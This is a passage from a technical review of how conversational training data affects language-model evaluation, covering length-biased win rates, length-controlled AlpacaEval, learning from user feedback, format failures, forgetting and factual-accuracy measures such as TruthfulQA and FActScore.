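On the benchmarks, however, the model trained on FLAN V2 had the highest MMLU score of all and beat the ShareGPT model on GSM and TydiQA. Training on ShareGPT raised the MMLU score from 42.5 to 49.2, but probably mostly by teaching the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. With five worked examples before each question, the base model scored 46.9 and the ShareGPT model 47.4.

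ShareGPT also lowered the TydiQA score from 47.4 to 30.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lost some ability in other languages because many of the datasets contain little multilingual text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT4-Alpaca uses the same requests as Alpaca, with answers from GPT-4, yet its TydiQA score was eight points lower. The test measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference, so a model that has learned to write long answers may lose points even when it is right.

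Multi-turn training doesn't explain the win rates either. Baize was trained on multi-turn data and Alpaca on single-turn data, both with short replies, and their win rates were almost the same, at 33.9 and 33.2 percent. GPT4-Alpaca was also trained on single-turn data, but with replies two and a half times as long as Alpaca's, and its win rate was 63.6 percent. GPT-4 also writes better replies than the model that generated Alpaca's data, so the higher win rate could come from length, quality or both.

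The human mixture combined FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and a larger mixture added GPT4-Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and ShareGPT. The model trained on the larger mixture had a win rate 12 points lower than the model trained on ShareGPT alone, but it scored 20.5 points higher on GSM and 16 points higher on TydiQA. A developer who looked only at win rates would have picked ShareGPT and missed its lower scores on these two benchmarks.

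### Longer answers and higher win rates

Across the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Each different token counts only once, so repetition doesn't raise the number. These counts alone would have predicted the models' ranking by win rate quite well.

A complete answer tends to use more distinct words than an incomplete one, so a fair judge could produce a similar pattern without counting words. Wang and colleagues thought GPT-4 was too capable on other tasks to be judging by token count alone. But its preferences clearly didn't match the models' abilities. In the later version of the paper, the 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model won 70.5 percent of comparisons and a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture won 61.8 percent, even though the larger model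 scored 59.0 on GSM and the ShareGPT model scored 27.0.

People's acceptability ratings and GPT-4's pairwise preferences also ranked one pair of models differently. In GPT-4's judgments, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture had a 48.6 percent win rate against Davinci-003, compared with 43.4 percent for the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture. Human raters found the 65-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable more often, even though those answers were apparently plainer.

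This reversal is only suggestive. The people judged 332 requests, while GPT-4 judged 805, and the people never compared these two models directly. The 5.2-point difference in win rate is only about twice its standard error if the two results are independent, and it was 1.8 points in the appendix of the June version.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's preferences, which can be written as:

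P(win) = σ( a + φ · tanh(d / s) + c · g )

Here σ converts any number into a probability, as in the DPO loss. The term a represents the model's general quality relative to the reference. The term d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the typical size of such differences. The function tanh flattens out, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The term g is the difficulty of the request, and c allows for a model that does relatively well or badly on hard requests. After fitting the formula, the researchers set d to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 requests.

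For example, suppose the quality and difficulty terms for a request add up to 0 and the length term is 0.6. The model's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.6), or about 65 percent. Without the length term it is σ(0), or 50 percent, so the model's whole advantage came from its longer answer.

Correcting for length makes the test much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and compared these answers with its normal ones. Its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent without the correction, and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent with it. Some of the effect remained for other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose corrected win rate rose from 18.2 percent when concise to 30.3 percent when detailed.

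Length control also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to the one produced by Chatbot Arena's volunteers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence that length control resists manipulation is stronger than the evidence that it matches people's preferences better.

The method has several limits:

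- **Extreme lengths.** *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the formula needs both long and short answers from every model. If dialogue data makes nearly all of a model's answers long, the correction has to guess how its short answers would have done.
- **Useful length.** Sometimes a longer answer really is more helpful. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues classified 50 percent as preferring expansive answers and 36 percent as preferring concise ones.
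- **Manipulation by cutting answers short.** Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left only its best ones intact. These answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7 percent, but a simple length correction turned it into 25.9. An added penalty in the fitting procedure reduced the corrected figure to 12.2.
- **Other biases.** The correction does nothing about a judge that favors lists or its own writing. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 percent, compared with 32.7 from GPT-4 and 28.2 from Claude 3 Opus. It was also more generous to other models, so only part of that gap is favoritism.

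The test also uses fairly simple English requests, which leaves out much of what people ask an assistant to do.

### Raters won over by style

Human raters can be misled in similar ways. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which.

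Evaluators rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so the win rate was lower. The result was still strong for a small open model, and the researchers write that it initially surprised them.

Results on factual tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings and did not improve scores on any benchmark tested, whereas using a larger base model improved both ratings and scores.

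The models closely imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 percent of the time, the most heavily trained model 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, answering the same request again, 83 percent. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with the same structure as ChatGPT, an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the differences it gave were completely wrong.

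Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time missed such errors because the answers sounded confident. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, which could be done by showing raters the same facts in different styles. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends as the crowdworkers, although it favored ChatGPT slightly more. The fall on Natural Questions may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match and the conversational data taught the models to write long answers. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers instead raised its score to 27, but part of that gain could also be due to format.

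### Learning from what users do next

The studies so far used real conversations as examples of good replies, which works less well now that a new model may already be better than the chatbot in the logs. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary SFT on Qwen3-4B, which had already been instruction-tuned. They used the replies in WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.9 to 18.9 percent. Many of the replies came from GPT-3.5, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. WildChat did improve open-ended answers in the Tülu 3 ablation, but those researchers were training a base model and had kept only GPT-4's replies.

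Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed learning from the user's next message instead. Their method calculates how probable each token of the logged reply is, then calculates it again with the next message included in the prompt as a hint. The difference for token i is

A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and o is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant adds an explanation, and the user objects. Once the model has seen the objection, the explanation becomes less probable, so training discourages those tokens but not the "yes". An unrelated next message produces differences close to zero and has little effect.

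The table gives length-controlled win rates before and after this training, which used about 14,000 conversations each time.

| Model | Conversations | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WildFeedback | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildFeedback | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random sample of WildChat | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | WildFeedback | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | WildFeedback | 50.4 | 51.8 |

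All five changes are positive, but only the 8.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B is clearly larger than chance variation. The other gains range from 0.9 to 2.6 points, and an ordinary win rate on 805 requests can have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. However, Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on a set of difficult mathematics and coding requests.

Jin and colleagues turned users' reactions into preference pairs. When a WildChat user asked for a correction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the criticized reply, and DPO trained the model to prefer the new version. In a second method, the model wrote 64 answers to each user request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's past conversations. Ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama model on 50 conversation turns each. The two methods won 72.6 and 74.0 percent of these comparisons.

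These are large effects, but the human study doesn't show how much the users' reactions contributed, because its baseline, the original Llama model, had received none of the extra training. The paper's automatic tests include better controls. One control model was trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback, and another on rankings made without the user's history.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Real conversations (%) |
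|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 21.8 | 20.9 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without user feedback | 31.0 | 34.7 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 38.5 | 35.2 | 52.0 |
| Rankings without user history | 73.3 | 77.0 | 47.9 |
| Rankings with user history | 83.4 | 77.9 | 51.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, user history seems to add ten points to the ordinary win rate but only 0.9 to the length-controlled win rate. User feedback adds 7.5 points before length control and 0.5 after it. Much of the apparent benefit of user information therefore came from longer answers, and most of the improvement on this test came from extra preference training.

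The last column comes from held-out WildChat conversations, where OpenAI's o3 compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Feedback raised the win rate by 5.7 points, and history raised it by 3.4. o3 took the user's earlier conversations into account, so it could favor a reply that suited that particular person, which isn't possible in AlpacaEval. However, these win rates aren't corrected for reply length.

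Learning from feedback improved scores much more when a reward model filtered out poor requests and rewrites. Filtering raised the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on real conversations and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests.

### Is user feedback too noisy, or do judges miss its value?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) casts more doubt on the value of users' reactions. When a strong model used this feedback to rewrite a weaker model's reply, the result was not necessarily better than a fresh answer from the strong model. Training on the feedback improved MT-bench scores but not scores on a harder test.

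Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in 500 good answers. In one, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models revised the answers with and without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

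A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the revision made with feedback in 27.2 percent of cases and the other in 37.8 percent, with 35.0 percent ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the revisions made with feedback had a win rate of 44.7 percent, even though they fixed more errors. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge still chose it just 54.6 percent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, it chose correctly in 80.9 percent of such cases.

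On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen3-8B. When only one revision fixed the problem, the judge picked it in 34 and 54 percent of cases, respectively. These figures are less reliable than those for planted errors, because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers. Its agreement score was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

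The planted errors are still good evidence that an LLM judge can undervalue a correction it would not have produced itself. A null result from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that user feedback is useless. But about half of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted applied only to the person who made them. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan version hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad.

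Praise can be misleading too. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small models practice tasks with simulated users by day. Each night, the models trained on the attempts that a separate model, the judge, considered successful based on the user's reaction. One version of the judge mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work.

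In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their task. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Interpreting feedback more accurately can't solve this problem, because the customers themselves didn't know the attempts had failed. Users may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them, which needs to be tested separately.

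### Helpfulness over several turns

AlpacaEval uses single requests, so it can't measure whether dialogue data taught a model to handle a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a more demanding test of fifteen models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving task. The models received either a complete request at once or an incomplete one that a simulated user clarified over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average in the conversations. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after the user supplied more information.

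Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They added a mediator that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests the models could do the tasks when the user's intent was explicit. From the user's point of view, though, working out what they want is part of being helpful, and an assistant can do this by asking a question before it answers.

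The simulated user also affects the score. Researchers often prompt an ordinary assistant to play the user, but Naous and colleagues found that assistants did worse when talking to a model trained on real users' messages. A test with unusually cooperative simulated users may therefore overstate how helpful an assistant will be in practice.

Replaying logged conversations, as Jin and colleagues did, doesn't require a simulated user. But each new reply follows the original chatbot's earlier replies, so the model being tested doesn't have to recover from its own misunderstandings. Live conversations can test this recovery if both models in an ablation face the same simulated user with the same goals. These multi-turn studies compared existing assistants, so they don't show whether adding dialogue data would reduce the drop.

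## Measuring general ability and factual accuracy

Training a model on conversations can make its answers more helpful but lower its scores on tests with definite answers. The model may have lost an ability, or it may just be answering in a form that the scoring software doesn't accept. Iyer and colleagues faced this uncertainty in 2022, when adding a little dialogue data lowered their model's scores.

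### Half a percent of dialogue

Iyer and colleagues trained OPT, Meta's 30-billion-parameter base model, on about 1,500 language tasks, then repeated the training with a mixture that was 0.5 percent dialogue. The 320,543 conversations came from six datasets that Meta had also used for its chatbot BlenderBot 3, and they ranged from small talk to a role-playing game. The model learned to predict every speaker's lines.

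The table gives scores for each category of task, first with no worked examples before the question and then with five. The researchers tested summarization only without examples.

| Task category | No examples, without dialogue | No examples, with dialogue | Five examples, without dialogue | Five examples, with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 63.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| Grammar correction | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
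| Stereotype detection | 58.9 | 51.9 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Word analogy | 17.2 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning | 2.6 | 2.6 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.5 | 40.2 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| Question answering, new tasks | 69.3 | 68.9 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| Summarization, new tasks | 18.1 | 20.6 | – | – |
| Toxicity detection | 60.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Dialogue | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Question answering, trained tasks | 87.6 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
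| Summarization, trained tasks | 31.3 | 31.1 | – | – |
| Average | 46.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 |

Almost all of the drop in the first average came from stereotype detection and word analogy. The other ten categories averaged 47.6 both with and without dialogue data.

The researchers read the answers in those two categories and found that the model had become worse at following the required format. Most of these tasks require a single word or a short phrase, and the score measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the correct answer is "winter" and the model writes "It would have to be winter", only one of its six words matches the reference, so a correct reply scores about 29 out of 100.

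The model trained with dialogue scored lower on stereotype detection, but Iyer and colleagues concluded that dialogue had not made it more biased, and the results with worked examples support them. Once five examples had shown the model what an answer should look like, the version trained with dialogue did slightly better than the one trained without it. Toxicity detection did fall with five examples, but there too the model struggled when it had to use special labels instead of "yes" or "no". The team left dialogue out of its final models.

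The size of the effect is uncertain. The baseline was the best of nine models that the team had trained without dialogue, each with a different limit on the number of examples per task. The other eight averaged between 44.2 and 45.7 without worked examples, a range that includes the dialogue model's 44.8. Their scores ranged from 47.9 to 60.2 on stereotype detection and from 8.8 to 15.1 on word analogy. The different limits may explain some of this variation, but repeating the experiment could have shown a much smaller drop.

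### Scoring format failures separately

A developer can check for this problem by sorting answers into three groups: correct, wrong, and not in the required format. The overall score is then

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

For example, suppose a model gives 980 valid answers to 1,000 questions before dialogue training and gets 686 of them right. Afterwards it gives 800 valid answers and gets 560 right. Its accuracy has fallen from 68.6 to 56.0 percent entirely because it gives fewer answers in a valid format, since 70 percent of its valid answers are right both times.

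Accuracy among valid answers can mislead if a model tends to break the format on hard questions, because the remaining questions are then easier. Retesting both models on every question is safer, either with worked examples or by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the allowed answers. Iyer and colleagues compared probabilities for MMLU, so the model couldn't give an invalid answer. A person can also read the invalid answers and mark those that contain the right answer.

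Training on data other than dialogue can also cause format failures. When the same team included worked examples in the training prompts, the model's word analogy score with five examples in the test prompt fell from 55.9 to between 35.9 and 42.9. Changing the separator between the examples at test time greatly reduced the problem, so the model still had the ability.

A format failure is still a fault if another program has to read the answer, so developers should report it separately instead of discarding the invalid answers.

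### Why later chat data gave better results

Later instruction-tuning mixtures that included conversations with AI assistants often improved open-ended answers, as WildChat did for Tülu 3. Those experiments differed from the OPT experiment in who was talking, which words the model learned to predict, how the data marked each speaker and how researchers scored the results.

Learning to predict whole conversations probably wasn't enough to cause the drop. Iyer and colleagues also added ordinary text from OPT's original training data and had the model predict all of it. At 5 percent of the mixture, the average without worked examples was 45.5, slightly below the baseline, but the average with five examples rose from 57.6 to 59.4. The word analogy score without examples rose from 17.2 to 20.0. The control is imperfect because web text doesn't contain the short conversational turns that may have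 taught the model to chat.

The scoring is a more convincing explanation. Even with the users' words masked, Wang and colleagues' ShareGPT model lost 17 points on TydiQA, another word-overlap test, while GPT-4 rated its open-ended answers highly. If Iyer's team had used a judge like GPT-4, their dialogue data might have looked more useful, although small talk between strangers rarely shows anyone carrying out a request.

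No experiment seems to have distinguished between these explanations. Researchers could do so by training four models, on either small talk or assistant conversations and with or without masking, and scoring each on short answers and open-ended requests.

### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

Training on new data can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Average scores may not show this, because learning one fact can offset forgetting another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that models got right before training and wrong afterwards.

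Some of these changes are just luck. If a model guesses at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance is roughly

(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are its accuracies. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rises from 60 to 62 percent, with 10 percent of questions changing from right to wrong and 12 percent from wrong to right. The formula attributes about 5 percentage points of each change to chance. The model has then really forgotten the answers to about 5 percent of the questions, even though its average improved.

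Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also produced moderate gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. The researchers note that earlier experiments often found much larger losses, such as a drop of about 10 percent on MMLU, but their training procedures differed from those developers normally use.

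Even these counts include some format failures. Some coding models put their answers inside code, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. The correction for chance doesn't remove these cases. The researchers also generated answers with some randomness, so the same model can get different results.

A model may also retain knowledge it no longer expresses. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps. To find out whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. This retraining couldn't have taught the model the tested facts, so any it recovered must have survived. The researchers concluded that the drop in accuracy was not a real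 loss of knowledge.

A model can sometimes recover some forgotten facts without retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model two sets of facts about fictional people, then trained it only on new facts whose answers resembled those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined.

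Their explanation starts with the fact that a model represents different people in partly similar ways. An update for one person therefore also affects the others:

speed of the shared shift = α × average error on the new facts

α measures how much the representations have in common. Early in training, the errors all push the model towards the new kind of answer, which hides the old answers without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts, a step in the network that rescales its internal values makes training reverse most of this shift. But smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's representations, the collapse disappeared.

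These facts were artificial, so ordinary conversations may not produce such a clear pattern. Still, a developer who finds a sudden loss of knowledge should test several saved versions of the model before concluding that the new data erased it.

### Mixing in earlier data

The most common way to reduce forgetting is to mix some of the earlier training data with the new data. The amount needed depends on the rest of the mixture. Iyer and colleagues chose 5 percent for a mixture that already covered more than a thousand tasks, but a narrower mixture can require far more.

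*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes tests on OLMo-2, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens of mathematics mixed with varying amounts of its original web text. Training mostly on mathematics gave the best school mathematics scores but lowered MMLU scores. With about 60 percent web text and a suitable learning rate, mathematics scores improved and MMLU scores held steady.

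The researchers had predicted a share of about 70 percent without doing these training runs. For each mixture, they calculated how far they could move the model in the direction of the next update before its predictions on other data, including the original text, got worse. Around 70 percent allowed the largest step without harming any of the tasks they checked. This method can narrow the choice with little compute, but they tested it on a stage before instruction tuning and didn't include conversations.

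*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) reports that a much smaller share of data from the earlier task was enough. Training a 250-million-parameter model on mathematics alone cut its accuracy from 81.0 to 16.5 percent on the earlier task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Drawing 6.2 percent of the training data from that task prevented the drop. With equal amounts of data from both tasks, the model scored 86.2 percent on the earlier task and 12.0 percent in mathematics, the same mathematics score as with training on mathematics alone.

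Random guessing between two or three labels would score well above 16.5 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels. If so, a few examples would be enough to restore the correct format. The experiment also mixed in examples of the same task it tested, so it doesn't show that 6 percent would preserve a model's knowledge in general.

Mixing in earlier training data can even help a model learn the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which a model trained on new data mixed with general text learned as much as it would have from up to 2.06 times as much new data alone. The benefit was greater when the original training had contained little data of the new kind.

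### What TruthfulQA measures

Researchers have often used TruthfulQA to test whether instruction tuning makes a model more accurate. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), it has 817 questions in 38 categories, including law and biology. One question is whether tap water is safe to drink. The correct answer is that it depends on where you are, and the other options are that it is safe and that it is unsafe.

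These questions can detect whether a model repeats popular myths, but they are a poor test of how much it knows. A model that has learned to answer cautiously could choose "it depends" without knowing the subject. Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, according to *HalluLens* (2025). When models write their own answers, they can score well for truthfulness by declining to say anything useful, so researchers need to measure informativeness too.

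Another weakness of the multiple-choice version was that a model could sometimes find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. In 2025 the test's creators released a version with just one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a simple classifier could still often pick the correct answer in this version from features such as its length, hedging or an opening negation, without checking any facts.

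The researchers then selected 476 question pairs in which these clues were almost useless. Their classifier scored 0.528 on these pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Developers testing dialogue data should prefer this smaller set, because conversations can easily teach a model to hedge. They should also check their training data for leaked test questions like those in UltraFeedback.

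Scoring written answers by word overlap can also give misleading results. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared a model before and after DPO using two such measures. One fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and the other rose from 0.20 to 0.54, probably because DPO had made the answers longer. A researcher using only one measure could have reported either a large loss or a large gain in truthfulness, depending on which they chose.

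### Giving credit for not answering

Short factual questions are easier to score, but plain accuracy gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero. A model that guesses can then only gain. One alternative is to subtract points for errors:

score = (correct − λ · wrong) / all questions

The penalty λ reflects how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model to say "I don't know" by substituting that phrase for the training answers to questions it couldn't answer. The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 36 correctly and 22 wrongly, and left 41 unanswered.

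On plain accuracy, a model that always answers would beat the abstaining model by getting 37 out of 100 questions right. If each error loses one point, the abstaining model scores about 14, and a model that always answers would need 57 correct answers to beat that. Researchers should report how often a model answers as well as how often its answers are right, since a model could reach 100 percent accuracy by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

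### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements. FActScore, an automatic test, splits the answer into short claims and checks each one against a reference such as Wikipedia. For example, "Alexander Fleming was a Scottish physician who discovered penicillin in 1938" contains four claims. Three are correct, but he discovered penicillin in 1928, so the score is 75 percent.

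Scoring answers only by the percentage of claims that are true favors short answers that stick to safe facts, so the original test penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues left out this penalty but counted the true and false claims, which makes it easier to see whether a change in the percentage came from true claims, false claims or both.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims per biography when given five worked examples and asked for biographies of 183 people. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 requests and answers from OpenAssistant, it averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 false claims. False claims increased by more than twice as much as correct ones, and the model's FActScore fell from 53.1 to 44.7.

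Part of the fall may be due to length, because the worked examples encouraged the base model to write short biographies. Attributing the whole fall to OpenAssistant's facts would require comparing different answers to the same requests.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Such comparisons test the common worry that teaching a model to state unfamiliar facts during instruction tuning also teaches it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by checking which facts their model could already state correctly, then varying the share of unfamiliar facts in its training data.

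The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. When the training data contained only unfamiliar facts, test accuracy was 37.5 percent if training stopped early and 25.8 percent after long training. Stopping early or filtering out the unfamiliar facts reduced this loss of accuracy.

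Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer answers. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on biographies the model had written unaided, and another copy on biographies it had written with a search tool. The biographies written with the search tool were more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4 compared with 39.1 for the unaided ones. But the copy trained on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7, while the other copy scored 37.9.

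DPO produced a larger gap. The score fell to 23.5 when the researchers always preferred biographies written with search to those written without it, and rose to 41.6 when they chose between the model's own biographies by accuracy. Training on answers with better facts made the model less accurate when it had to write without the search tool.

The FLAME method applies this lesson to general requests. A model first classifies each request by whether it needs a factual answer. For requests that do, the training data uses answers from the base model, prompted with five worked examples. For the rest, it uses the human answers. A later DPO stage uses two kinds of preference pairs, one for following instructions and one for factual accuracy. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

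| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

FLAME's SFT stage removed 7.3 false claims and 1.2 correct ones per biography. After DPO, its model made slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer false ones than the standard model, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer claims. On AlpacaEval, it won 51.2 percent of comparisons with the standard model, which is practically a tie. However, the SFT stage didn't improve factual accuracy on a separate set of 141 factual requests, where the FActScore was 54.2 with FLAME and 54.4 without it.

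These goals conflicted in the standard DPO stage. The resulting model won 72.9 percent of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval, but its biographies were about a fifth longer and contained 8.2 more false claims.

Lin and colleagues didn't check which facts in the human answers were new to the model, so they only inferred the role of unfamiliar facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the idea more directly on newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before this training.

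In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96 percent when the researchers trained only on known facts. This confirms the 2024 result and shows that the loss came from learning new facts rather than from learning to answer questions.

The cause seems to be more specific than a general habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. If training on unknown facts simply taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm.

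They also tried names that were partly realistic. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and finally 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representation. A simple account of the effect on one old fact is

change = learning rate × push towards the new answer × similarity of the two subjects

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. This effect is related to the mechanism that Palit and colleagues describe, and it doesn't show whether the model has lost the old fact or just can't retrieve it.

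Two changes to training reduced the problem. The first was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. The model then learned to answer questions but hardly any new facts, and kept 93 percent accuracy on the old ones. The second, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalizes it for moving too far from the predictions of a frozen copy saved early in training:

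loss = SFT loss + λ · difference from the frozen copy's predictions

With self-distillation, the drop shrank from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca to see whether ordinary instruction data has the same effect. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers on AlpacaEval and how accurate each model was on facts left out of the training data.

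| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | Factual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any run, but only 2.6 points below the base model. Accuracy therefore fell much less with real instruction data than in the controlled experiment. The researchers also took the AlpacaEval scores from an earlier point in training than the accuracy scores, so a developer who stopped training there might have lost even less accuracy.

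Another remedy is to change the order of the data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced false answers. This would be easier than filtering a whole collection of conversations by checking every statement against the model's knowledge.

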